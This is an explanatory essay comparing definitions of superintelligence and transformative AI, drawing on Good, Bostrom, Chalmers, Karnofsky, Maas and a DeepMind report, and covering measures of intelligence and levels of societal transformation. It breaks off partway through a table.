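# Superintelligence and Transformative AI: What Each Term Means and How They Differ

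## Defining advanced AI by what it can do or by what it changes

Superintelligence and transformative AI are both terms for very advanced artificial intelligence (AI), but the first is defined by the system's abilities and the second by its consequences. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Transformative AI is AI that causes a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. The terms overlap, and many forecasts include both.

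Suppose that a company builds a system that outthinks every living scientist in every field, then leaves it on an isolated computer in a laboratory, where nobody acts on anything it produces. That system is a superintelligence, even though it has changed nothing outside the laboratory. Suppose instead that a company builds an office program that handles invoices, schedules and routine letters about as well as an average clerk, and never better. It costs almost nothing to run, so nearly every employer on earth adopts it, and over some decades the way people work and live changes as much as it did when their ancestors left farms for factories. If the change really is that large, the program is transformative AI, even though nobody would call it superintelligent.

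Superintelligence is a capability-based concept, which classifies AI by what the system can do regardless of how it is used, while transformative AI is an effect-based concept, which classifies AI by the change it causes, or could cause, in society. *Transformative AI*, a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, makes the same distinction. It groups superintelligence with artificial general intelligence as terms for capabilities, and reserves transformative AI for effects on human well-being, which might come through the world economy, the power of states or international security.

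Some definitions of transformative AI include the words "or could cause", so they require only the potential for a great change. The laboratory system may well meet these definitions too, since it could cause such a change if people used it. The distinction between what a system can do and what it changes still holds, but it is less sharp than the two stories suggest. To estimate what a system could cause, we have to estimate its capabilities and also assume who would use them and how widely.

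### Why a writer on risk has to choose

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, separates three moments that AI forecasts tend to treat as one. A capability exists once some system has it, most likely inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when widely used products and workflows include the capability. Transformation begins when the effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics become measurable.

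The gaps between these moments can be long. American factories began to adopt electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across manufacturing. But the gaps can also be short. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself. So a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different events.

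People who write about the risks of AI have to decide whether to track what a system can do or what it changes, and the choice depends on the harm in question. A system that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is dangerous as soon as it works, even with one copy and one user, whereas a system that displaces clerks does more harm as more employers adopt it. Sarma and colleagues therefore want capability to inform safety and security measures, while labour and education policy can follow economic change, which leaves more time to observe and adjust. They also report that in wargames held in 2024, participants' policy recommendations varied dramatically with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had.

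Defining advanced AI by general capability misses narrow systems that have major effects by doing one thing well. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) points out that terms such as "human-level AI" imply that most concern belongs to systems that are human-like or sufficiently general. A definition based on effects includes narrow systems, but possibly too late to be useful. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (Maas, 2023) warns that people may be able to judge a system transformative only after it has had time to spread through the economy.

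### Four families of terms and three purposes

That warning comes from a much larger survey of the vocabulary. Maas collected 101 definitions of advanced AI, covering 69 terms, and sorted them into four families by the feature each definition picks out. He thinks it is more sensible to ask what a definition is for than which one is correct, and he distinguishes three purposes. Researchers who want to build advanced AI need to agree on what belongs to their field, where it is heading and by what steps. People who study AI as a force in society need terms that help them trace its effects. People who want to regulate AI need terms that work in law, preferably ones that let them tell before a model's release whether the rules cover it. A badly chosen legal term can cause the law based on it to fail.

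| Family | What puts a system in it | Some of its terms | Purpose it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | The kind of intelligence it has: general, autonomous, human-like, beyond human | Strong AI, artificial general intelligence, superintelligence | Building |
| Development path | The route its makers took | Seed AI, whole-brain emulation | Building |
| Societal change | How far it alters society, whatever its cognitive abilities | General-purpose technology, transformative AI | Studying |
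| Critical capability | A specific power that could have extreme effects | High-level machine intelligence, prepotent AI | Studying and regulating |

Seed AI is a minimal starting program that improves itself, and whole-brain emulation is a detailed software model of a brain. Critch and Krueger use "prepotent AI" to mean AI that would transform the world once deployed and that humanity could not then stop.

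The four families only partly match the division between capability and effect. Form and critical capability both concern what a system can do, but a term of form describes the whole intellect, whereas a critical capability can be a single skill, such as hacking or persuasion, in an otherwise unremarkable system. Development path concerns neither capability nor effect, since knowing how a system was developed reveals little about the result. Maas classifies prepotent AI as a critical capability, but it belongs on both sides of the division because the capability is the ability to have a certain effect.

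Maas generally places superintelligence under form and transformative AI under societal change, but he classifies each definition separately, and some don't fit this pattern. He lists seven definitions of superintelligence under form, plus an eighth, of "machine superintelligence", that he also lists under societal change because it requires the system both to surpass human cognition and to be capable of revolutionary technological and economic advances. One of his six definitions of transformative AI mentions no effects. It describes AI that goes beyond a narrow task but falls short of superintelligence, so it defines a level of capability and is mislabelled as transformative AI.

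OpenAI's charter describes artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, a definition that is similarly hard to classify. Maas groups it with the terms based on societal change. Sarma and colleagues adopt similar wording but treat it as a matter of measurable task performance. Their reading seems better, because a machine could outperform people at most paid work before any employer had bought it, when nothing in society would have changed.

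### The neighbouring terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks a human can, at about human level. It is less demanding than superintelligence, which AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI safety, ranks as by far the most demanding of the common terms. Definitions of AGI differ in which human they use as the standard. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) use the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many of these tasks, because AI models had become superhuman in many respects before they were general enough to qualify. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) use a well-educated adult. They adapt the test batteries that psychologists use on people and convert the results into a score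 on which 100 per cent is AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 per cent, and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

The choice of definition can determine whether a system counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) uses five families of definition to test the bold claim that current generative systems already are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Definitions based on task performance could support the claim, but those based on a ladder of capability levels, on psychological testing or on how efficiently a system learns new skills did not. Economic definitions were inconclusive because there was too little evidence that the systems were replacing labour. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight now. The disagreement among the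 definitions is harder to dismiss, because more evidence about the systems would not by itself settle which definition to apply.

High-level machine intelligence is the usual term in surveys of expert opinion, and its meaning has also changed over time. Müller and Bostrom, in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), defined it as AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), used a much stricter definition, under which unaided machines must accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They also told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", which separates capability from effect.

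Respondents to the 2023 survey may not have followed the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. The combined forecast gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of being feasible by 2047. A separate group answered a question about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and their combined forecast reached even odds only in 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Sarma and colleagues explain the later date by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, but that misdescribes the question, which carried the same instruction about feasibility. Grace and colleagues do not know what caused the gap of about 70 years. They suspect a framing effect, and allow that some people read adoption into the question about occupations despite its wording.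 If so, even specialists find it hard to separate a machine's capability from its adoption.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) borrows a simpler definition, getting the AI to "try to do the right thing" by human standards. A misaligned AI pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues describe misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, whether those of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Alignment is separate from both capability and effect, since a weak system can be misaligned and do little harm, while an obedient one can transform the world on behalf of whoever controls it.

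Takeoff is the transition from one level of AI capability or impact to a much higher one. Writers choose different levels, so they need to state which ones they mean. Müller and Bostrom measured takeoff from high-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. The forecaster Tom Davidson, in the model that Sarma and colleagues describe, also considers the transition from AI that slightly speeds up research to AI that can fully replace human researchers. Two people who expect a "fast takeoff" may therefore have different events in mind.

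Gross world product, the world's total economic output in a year, gives forecasters a way to measure the effects of AI. They often take transformative AI to mean AI that makes economic growth ten times faster. Output that grows by 3 per cent a year doubles in about 23 years, and at 30 per cent a year it doubles in under three. Not every transformation would speed up growth, however. A government that gained complete surveillance of its citizens might change the nature of political life without changing the growth rate.

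### Where the two terms came from

The term "superintelligence" came out of philosophy and writing about the future. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) traces the idea from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of "ultraintelligence", to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who replaced Good's word with "superintelligence". Both were interested in what would follow from an intellect well above our own, so they naturally defined superintelligence by its intellect. The word has since moved into business and politics. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that Microsoft now speaks of "Humanist Superintelligence", that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, increasingly names superintelligence rather than AGI as the goal, and that campaigners issued a "Statement on Superintelligence" in late 2025 calling for a prohibition.

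Karnofsky (2016) introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) as it prepared to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority. He judged a cause's importance by how many people it affects, how deeply, and its highest imaginable impact. As a benchmark for the highest impact, he chose the largest changes in history, the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Whether a machine was conscious or had the full range of human abilities didn't matter for this purpose, and he meant the term to be mostly less restrictive than superintelligence, AGI or high-level machine intelligence. The Center for the Governance of AI adopted his definition in 2018, and forecasters such as Davidson and Ajeya Cotra built models around the concept. The term has spread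 less widely than "superintelligence", and Maas counts it among the drawbacks of terms defined by societal change that many of them are little known outside academic debate.

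## What superintelligence means

The oldest definition still in use is I. J. Good's. Good (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument depends on the word "all", because designing machines is one of those activities. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

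A definition of superintelligence has to specify whom the machine must outperform (the comparison class), by how much (the margin), and over how wide a range of activities (the breadth). Good chose the cleverest individual, a large but unquantified margin, and every intellectual activity. Later writers have kept the general idea but changed all three.

### The main definitions

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom counts social skills and wisdom among these fields, as well as creativity in science. A machine that was brilliant at physics but had poor social skills would not qualify. The definition does not require the intellect to be conscious or to be built in a particular way, so it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

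In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reworded the definition to require that a superintelligence "greatly" outdo humans at cognitive work in nearly every domain "of interest". The comparison changed from the best human brains to "humans", which could mean a typical person, the best person in each field, or everybody working together. The phrase "of interest" excludes domains nobody cares about, but the definition doesn't specify who decides which those are. These ambiguities make little difference for the case Bostrom had in mind, a machine far beyond everyone at everything, but they matter a good deal for a machine close to the threshold.

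The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes two levels of machine intelligence above the human level. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, by any margin. AI++, which he also calls superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This comparison requires a single scale of intelligence covering mice, people and machines, which Chalmers admits he is assuming. Shanahan (2012) keeps the label AI+ for a machine of "significantly greater cognitive sophistication", a description meant to rely less on a notional scale.

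In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting events and steering them towards some outcome. They define a superintelligence as much more capable than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem that leaves room for substantial improvement on human performance. That condition is sensible, because any careful adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a machine's inability to play it better shouldn't disqualify it. The book's use of the term is not quite consistent, however. It also applies the term to an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task, which drops the large margin, and it describes the machines Yudkowsky and Soares fear as smarter than humanity collectively, which compares them with all humans together instead of with each individual. *The Problem*, a statement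 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, uses a broader definition still, requiring the AI to substantially surpass humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones.

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) require a superintelligence to have superhuman ability across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity. It must outperform large groups of human experts, which is a much higher standard than Good's.

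| Definition | Comparison class | Margin | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good: ultraintelligent machine | The cleverest individual | "Far" | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field, social skills included |
| Bostrom, 2014 | "Humans", unspecified | "Greatly" | Virtually all domains of interest |
| Chalmers: AI+ | The most intelligent human | Any | No fields named; one overall measure |
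| Chalmers: AI++ | The most intelligent human | At least the gap between that human and a mouse | No fields named; one overall measure |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Any human | "Much more capable" | Almost all prediction and steering problems with room for improvement |
| MIRI | "Humans", unspecified | Substantial | All capacities |
| Genewein and colleagues | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Reliably better, and about ten times faster | Virtually all tasks and domains of human activity |

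Most of the definitions state their margin with an adverb, which cannot settle a borderline case; only the DeepMind definition gives numbers. The definitions differ less in breadth than their wording suggests, since nearly all of them allow a few exceptions. They differ most in their comparison class.

### Whether the machine must outperform organisations

Bostrom wrote in 1998 that companies and the scientific community are not superintelligences, even though they do many things that no individual can. He argued that they are not intellects and that in many fields they perform much worse than a single human brain. For example, he noted that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

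Under Bostrom's 1998 definition, an organisation does not count as a superintelligence, and a machine does not have to beat one to qualify. Suppose a machine is much better at aeronautics than the best living engineer, but cannot design a whole airliner as well as a manufacturer's design department can. It meets Bostrom's standard in that field, but under the DeepMind definition it would also have to outdo the department.

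Genewein and colleagues define the performance of a human collective as the best that a large, well-coordinated group, recruited from the entire human population, could hypothetically achieve, whether through its single best member or through a team of ideal size. Any system that beats this collective therefore also beats every individual. They chose such a high level partly to avoid separating individuals from groups, which is hard with AI because one system may consist of millions of instances running in parallel.

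A human standard of this kind rises as people's tools improve. In the extreme case, a group of people could meet any challenge by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer, so no machine could ever surpass them. The DeepMind definition therefore limits the human group to the tools and knowledge available in 2010. The machine must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, who work on a single problem for ten years. It must also finish in perhaps a tenth of that time or less.

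Genewein and colleagues considered and rejected another definition, under which a system is superintelligent once adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference to its performance. They call this "human obsolescence", and they think it might set a much higher bar, since people who work with powerful AI may keep contributing for a long time. They also think it is misleading, because even a system that needed no human help with its thinking would still need people to direct it towards results that people find worthwhile.

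The demanding standard suits machines that can copy themselves, but it has drawbacks. Nobody will ever assemble the control group, so any verdict has to rest on judgement. The standard also excludes some very capable systems. A system that outthought every living person in every field but fell short of a whole research field would be a superintelligence by Good's definition and by Bostrom's 1998 definition, while DeepMind would place it somewhere on the way there. Genewein and colleagues allow that even a system at the level of a human expert across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence. Two forecasters can therefore agree about what machines will be able to do in a given year and still disagree about whether superintelligence will have arrived.

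Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) compared AI with more than an individual human before DeepMind did. They described an intelligence explosion as ending in systems whose capabilities "far surpass those of biological humanity as a whole". This is a higher bar than surpassing a group of tens of thousands, but they used it to describe the outcome and did not build a test around it.

### Speed, collective and quality

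None of these definitions requires the machine to be better in any particular way. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), posted to a mailing list, distinguished weak superintelligence from strong. The weak kind is a human-like mind running fast, such as a human brain copied onto a computer. At a thousand times normal speed, it would have a thousand times as many thoughts in a day, and the world would seem a thousand times slower to it. The strong kind is also better in quality. Bostrom wrote that no amount of speeding up would make a dog's brain equivalent to a human one, and that some people think machines could surpass us as we surpass dogs. He added that the distinction might not be clear-cut.

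In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, describes them. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller interacting intellects, and its makers can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot do at all, though it need not be faster or better at the tasks they can do.

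The collective form departs from Bostrom's 1998 position that companies were not superintelligences, partly because they were not intellects. That reason is weak once a group of minds can in principle be a superintelligence, and an ordinary company is now excluded because it does not perform well enough.

Each form is good at different things, and Bostrom calls the tasks it can do for itself its direct reach. The reading guide gives the simple example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who thought and typed ten times faster would find it in about a tenth of the time, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. A collective does best when its members can work on separate parts of a task at the same time. Bostrom considers the three forms equal in indirect reach, meaning what they could get done in the end, because any of them could eventually build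 the other two.

The guide also questions whether the three belong on one list. A baker can improve by baking faster or by baking better cakes, and adding more bakers seems to be a means to one of these rather than a third way to improve. Speed is easy to measure, but nobody knows what it would mean for a mind to have ten times the quality, because quality can improve in so many ways.

Bostrom draws on all three forms to explain why he expects machines to pull far ahead of humans. According to the guide, the components of a digital mind could run ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Its makers could also give it far more components than fit inside a skull, edit its software and duplicate it at will. These facts about hardware and copying support the case for greater speed and numbers much more directly than the case for greater quality.

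### A mathematical measure of intelligence

Adverbs such as "greatly" would matter less if intelligence had a unit. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to supply a measure, and both are among the authors of the DeepMind report that now uses it. They went through some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, according to *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), and distilled them into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned that sentence into a formula:

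Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent, anything that receives observations and rewards and responds with actions. An environment μ is a program that generates the observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, and a technical condition keeps the total finite. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ(π), adds up how well it does in all of them.

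The term 2^(−K(μ)) weights each environment by its complexity, and every extra bit of complexity halves the weight. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has about one in a million, so success in the simpler environment counts about a thousand times as much. Legg and Hutter wanted the measure to favour agents that try simple explanations before complicated ones.

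An agent called AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed so far, treats simpler ones as more likely, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Genewein and colleagues place AIXI at the far end of a continuum that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence, and call that end "universal AI". No computer could carry out AIXI's calculation, so nobody can build it, but increasingly powerful systems could approximate it. A more specialised learning algorithm may well do better on a particular benchmark, and AIXI is certain to do best only as the set of tasks gets broader and broader.

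The formula includes no measure of human performance, so it cannot show where superintelligence begins. Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the score literally. The score gives them a way to treat superintelligence as a region well above human level on a continuum, with no sharp threshold, and some formal reason to think the continuum has an upper limit.

The formula also leaves out time and other resources. The environment does not change until the agent makes its next move, so a mind and a copy of it running a thousand times faster get the same score. Many people would count this as a defect. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defined intelligence as the optimal use of limited resources, including time, and Muehlhauser and Salamon likewise divide what an agent achieves by the resources it uses. Legg and Hutter disagreed, calling the addition of resource limits "either superfluous, or wrong".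 This makes DeepMind's definition a little odd, because it requires a superintelligence to work about ten times faster than a human collective but is based on a measure that does not account for speed.

The weights depend only on how short a description each environment has, not on how much it matters to people. Running a hospital matters far more to us than most short programs do, but it takes far longer to describe, so it gets less weight. Genewein and colleagues suggest that anyone who finds the set of all computable tasks too broad could restrict it to tasks of current and future human interest. If the restriction is strict, however, many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal no longer hold. The environment also supplies the agent's goals, as rewards, so a high score shows that the agent can pursue the goals it is given, but not what it would pursue if left to itself.

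Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that produces a given output. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* describes the definition as purely theoretical and unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) considers ways to make it more practical, such as using a smaller set of environments or Jürgen Schmidhuber's Speed Prior, which gives less weight to environments that take a long time to compute.

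### Four test cases

Stockfish, the leading chess engine, beats every human by a wide margin. In chess, it therefore outperforms enough people, and by enough, to meet those requirements in every definition that compares a system with individuals. But it only plays chess, so it is clearly not a superintelligence. MIRI uses Stockfish to show that pursuing a goal relentlessly is not enough for superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues exclude AlphaGo, which plays Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because they are also too narrow.

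*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, Reason's hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, objects that markets already meet their definition of intelligence because markets both predict and steer. Yudkowsky and Soares had more or less granted this, since they define intelligence as whatever does the work of intelligence. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on the book's website, gives the stock market as an example because it forecasts short-term share prices across a huge range of companies far better than any individual can. But the website calls this a narrow domain, and an intelligence limited to a narrow domain is not a superintelligence, however well it performs there.

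Corporations have more breadth than markets, but they are slow. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target. An employee can react at once, but the company as a whole has no time to think about it. The organisation's intelligence contributes only through decisions made months or years earlier, such as what procedures to write and whether to put someone on the door. So a corporation fails Bostrom's 1998 test for roughly the reason he gave. It also fails DeepMind's test, almost by definition, because a superintelligence has to beat an ideal group of experts, and a real company is at most as good as that group.

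A human-level mind that runs a thousand times faster than a person would get through a year of thinking in under nine hours. Definitions differ on whether that makes it a superintelligence. Under the definition in Bostrom's *FAQ*, it would be a weak superintelligence. Chalmers would not call it a superintelligence, because he treats intelligence as independent of speed. Under Good's definition, the answer depends on whether an ordinary mind with unlimited patience could do everything a genius can, which nobody knows.

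DeepMind's numbers allow a rough calculation for the same mind. Twenty thousand experts, a low reading of "tens of thousands", do 200,000 years of work in a decade. The machine has to beat them in a tenth of the time, and in that one year the fast mind does 1,000 years of thinking. That is 1/200 of the experts' total, and it is the thinking of an average person, not an expert. A single mind spends no time in meetings or explaining itself to colleagues, but that advantage is probably too small to close the gap, so the fast mind most likely fails.

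The same arithmetic gives the opposite result for a hundred million human-level copies that run at ordinary speed and coordinate well. In one year they do 100 million years of work, 500 times what the experts do in ten years. Copies of an average mind are not experts, but one copy can study a field, and its owner can then duplicate the trained copy as often as the work requires. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying, memories included, and the ability to share what each instance learns among the advantages of digital minds over biological ones.

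The arithmetic doesn't show whether the work can be divided among copies. In the discussion beneath *Superintelligence 5*, a commenter reported that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably rose by about as much, and concluded that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. Another replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. Neither offered evidence that could decide between the two explanations. Copies that share memories might largely avoid the problem if it arises because researchers cannot absorb one another's results, but not if the remaining discoveries are just harder. Identical copies may also share blind spots, whereas different people can get stuck at different points.

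It is unclear whether a hundred million copies would be one superintelligence or a very large workforce. Bostrom's 1998 objection that companies "are not intellects" might apply to them, although he allowed that a superintelligence could be an ensemble of networked computers. DeepMind's definition doesn't address the question, and leaving it out seems better, because the number of minds makes little practical difference if the copies together outperform a research field at virtually everything.

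### Whether "intelligence" has one meaning

The most serious complaint about the concept is that its defenders keep changing what they mean by "intelligence". *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* (2018), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds three meanings in Bostrom's book. Sometimes intelligence means the ability to perform most or all of the cognitive tasks that people can, sometimes a single quantity like IQ that can go up or down, and sometimes planning skill, meaning prediction and the choice of means to ends.

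The essay argues that Bostrom needs a different meaning of "intelligence" at each step of his argument. He expects a superintelligence to acquire "superpowers" such as hacking, social manipulation and scientific research. This is plausible if intelligence means a wide range of abilities, but it doesn't follow from a high IQ or skill at planning. He also expects intelligence to grow faster the more of it there is, which requires intelligence to be a quantity. Finally, he holds that a machine could be extremely intelligent and still want something absurd, such as a universe full of paperclips. That is easy to believe of a machine that only plans, but the essay argues that it is very hard to believe of a mind with the full range of human abilities, which include pondering moral dilemmas and examining one's own goals. The essay concludes that no single meaning makes all of Bostrom's predictions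 likely together.

This doesn't succeed as a criticism of the definition. "Virtually all domains" only needs to describe the range of fields in which the machine is compared with people, one field at a time. If a machine does better than people in every field, it is ahead of them however the fields are weighted, so no overall score is necessary. A few exceptions matter little unless somebody gives those fields enormous weight. The definition also includes the superpowers, because hacking, persuasion and research are among the domains in which the machine has to excel. The essay quotes Bostrom's definition without the word "greatly", but restoring it would only require a margin in each field, not a common scale.

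The paperclip argument is more difficult, but Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to it because planning and range do not conflict in their account. Persuading a committee means steering people, and scientific research combines prediction with the steering needed to run experiments, so a mind that can predict and steer in every domain has the full range. Its goals are a separate matter. The website for If Anyone Builds It notes that two generals on opposite sides of a war may be equally skilled. One reader of the 2018 essay made a similar historical point, that people with a deep grasp of literature, a gift for moral philosophy and great social skill have still had monstrous desires. That is good evidence that range does not guarantee decent goals. It is weaker evidence about paperclips, since all those people were human and wanted recognisably human things. The essay's opposing view rests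 on its author's sense of what is likely.

The critic has a better case on growth. The same reader answered that an AI could improve itself along several variables at once, so nobody has to assume a single quantity. Chalmers had anticipated the difficulty in 2010 and restated his argument without a general measure of intelligence. He thought it was enough that some capacity helps its possessor build systems with more of that capacity, and that the other abilities we care about tend to rise with it. This is the best reply available, but making it means conceding part of the critic's point. A machine might get steadily better at designing AI while its judgement of people hardly improved, and it would then never become a superintelligence under definitions that require breadth. Whether abilities do rise together has to be learned by studying AI systems.

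## What transformative AI means

A definition of transformative AI needs some way to judge the size of a historical change, but not a scale of intelligence. In 2016, Karnofsky offered a rough definition and, because it left so much to the reader's judgement, a detailed one as well. Under the rough definition, AI is transformative if it "precipitates" a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a greater one. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies if it meets any one of three conditions.

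### Karnofsky's three conditions

The first condition is that AI systems can do everything human scientists would have to do to develop another technology, without human help, and that people eventually regard that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky didn't assume that such systems would work alone, since they might make faster progress alongside people. He required the ability to work alone to distinguish them clearly from the AI of 2016.

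The second condition is that AI systems can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up the majority of the world's full-time jobs, or accounted for more than half of the world's wages, or both. AI could meet one threshold without meeting the other, because pay varies so much between countries and professions that a minority of jobs could account for more than half of all wages.

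It matters that Karnofsky fixed the year. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a draft research agenda for economists, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2024) object to the investor Vinod Khosla's proposal to look for AI that can do 80 per cent of the tasks in 80 per cent of jobs. They argue that the set of human tasks changes as machines take over some of them, and that machines have probably already taken over more than 80 per cent of what people did in 1800. Applied to the jobs of 1800, Karnofsky's condition identifies the machinery of the industrial age as transformative, which is roughly right, although most of that machinery needed somebody to run it.

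The third condition covers technology that is itself centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, if it becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition of the same size. Karnofsky wrote that whether a dramatic leap in surveillance would count depends on how it plays out.

Karnofsky says that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thinks anything that meets the detailed one would quite likely meet the rough one. A machine that could do most of the jobs of 2016 at the right price, but that every government banned, would meet the detailed definition through the jobs condition. It would not meet the rough one, because it would not bring about any change. An AI that made human scientists many times more productive, but was useless without them, would meet the rough definition if their inventions set off a new industrial revolution. It arguably would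 not meet the detailed one, because it could not do research unaided or do most jobs, and it need not be part of the inventions that changed the world.

The mismatch arises because the conditions for science and for AI-centred technology include the transition itself, so nobody can be sure that a system meets them until the transition has happened. But a system can meet the jobs condition as soon as it is finished. Karnofsky gave two reasons for thinking that such a system would be enough. It would probably transform the economy, and an AI with such a broad range would probably be far better than people in some fields, and so likely to meet one of the other conditions too.

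### How large a change counts

Karnofsky's colleagues found that most people who read the rough definition thought it meant something much smaller than he intended. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser partly blames the popular phrase "4th industrial revolution", which sounds similar but generally refers to a far smaller change.

To show the difference, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. They also changed much more than during the second and third industrial revolutions, which people count when they speak of a fourth. The agricultural revolution isn't on the charts because it mostly happened before anybody kept records, so the comparison relies on the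 first industrial revolution alone.

Other writers used looser definitions. Allan Dafoe, who works on AI governance, wrote in 2018 of "advanced AI that could lead to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". A year later he and Baobao Zhang wrote of systems whose long-term impacts "may be as profound as the industrial revolution". Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone collect these definitions in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* and ask what would count as radical, and what would make a change comparable to the industrial revolution. The definition mentioned earlier, which covers only the range of capability between a narrow task and superintelligence, comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. It excludes superintelligence, whereas under the other three definitions a superintelligence that transformed the world would also be transformative AI.

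*Beyond the AI Hype*, a Centre for Future Generations report for policymakers in the European Union, reviews the competing definitions and adopts Dafoe's because it is broad. Dafoe's definition is useful mainly because it explicitly includes changes in power. The balance of power between states, or between a government and its citizens, can shift enormously without much effect on anybody's income.

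### Three levels of transformation

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone tried to make the term more precise by drawing on the history of technology. They argue that all transformative changes are practically irreversible but differ in how broad and how extreme they are.

A change is irreversible in their sense if its effects last a long time, undoing it is impossible or extremely costly, and it creates, destroys or damages something that has no functional equivalent. They call such changes "practically" irreversible because nobody can be certain what is impossible in theory. A change qualifies if no motivated group has the will, knowledge and resources to reverse it. For example, an attempt to abolish electricity now would very likely kill enormous numbers of people, because hospitals and trade depend on it. Nuclear weapons changed the calculations behind any war between great powers, and nobody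 can erase the knowledge of how to build them.

Irreversibility alone doesn't make a technology transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone cite the QWERTY keyboard as a technology that society can no longer easily abandon, yet it transformed very little. Requiring irreversibility also excludes some serious harms. Their framework leaves out racial and gender bias in AI systems because, they argue, societies have made much progress against such bias over the past century and can therefore reverse it to a significant degree.

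Breadth is the number of areas of life that a change affects. Electricity altered nearly all of them, while nuclear technology mainly affected warfare, international relations and energy. Extremity is the size of the change relative to its period. Despite its breadth, electricity did not, in their view, by itself shift measures of human well-being as sharply as the industrial revolution did. They derive three levels from these distinctions.

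| Level | What the AI has the potential to cause | Historical analogue | AI that might reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
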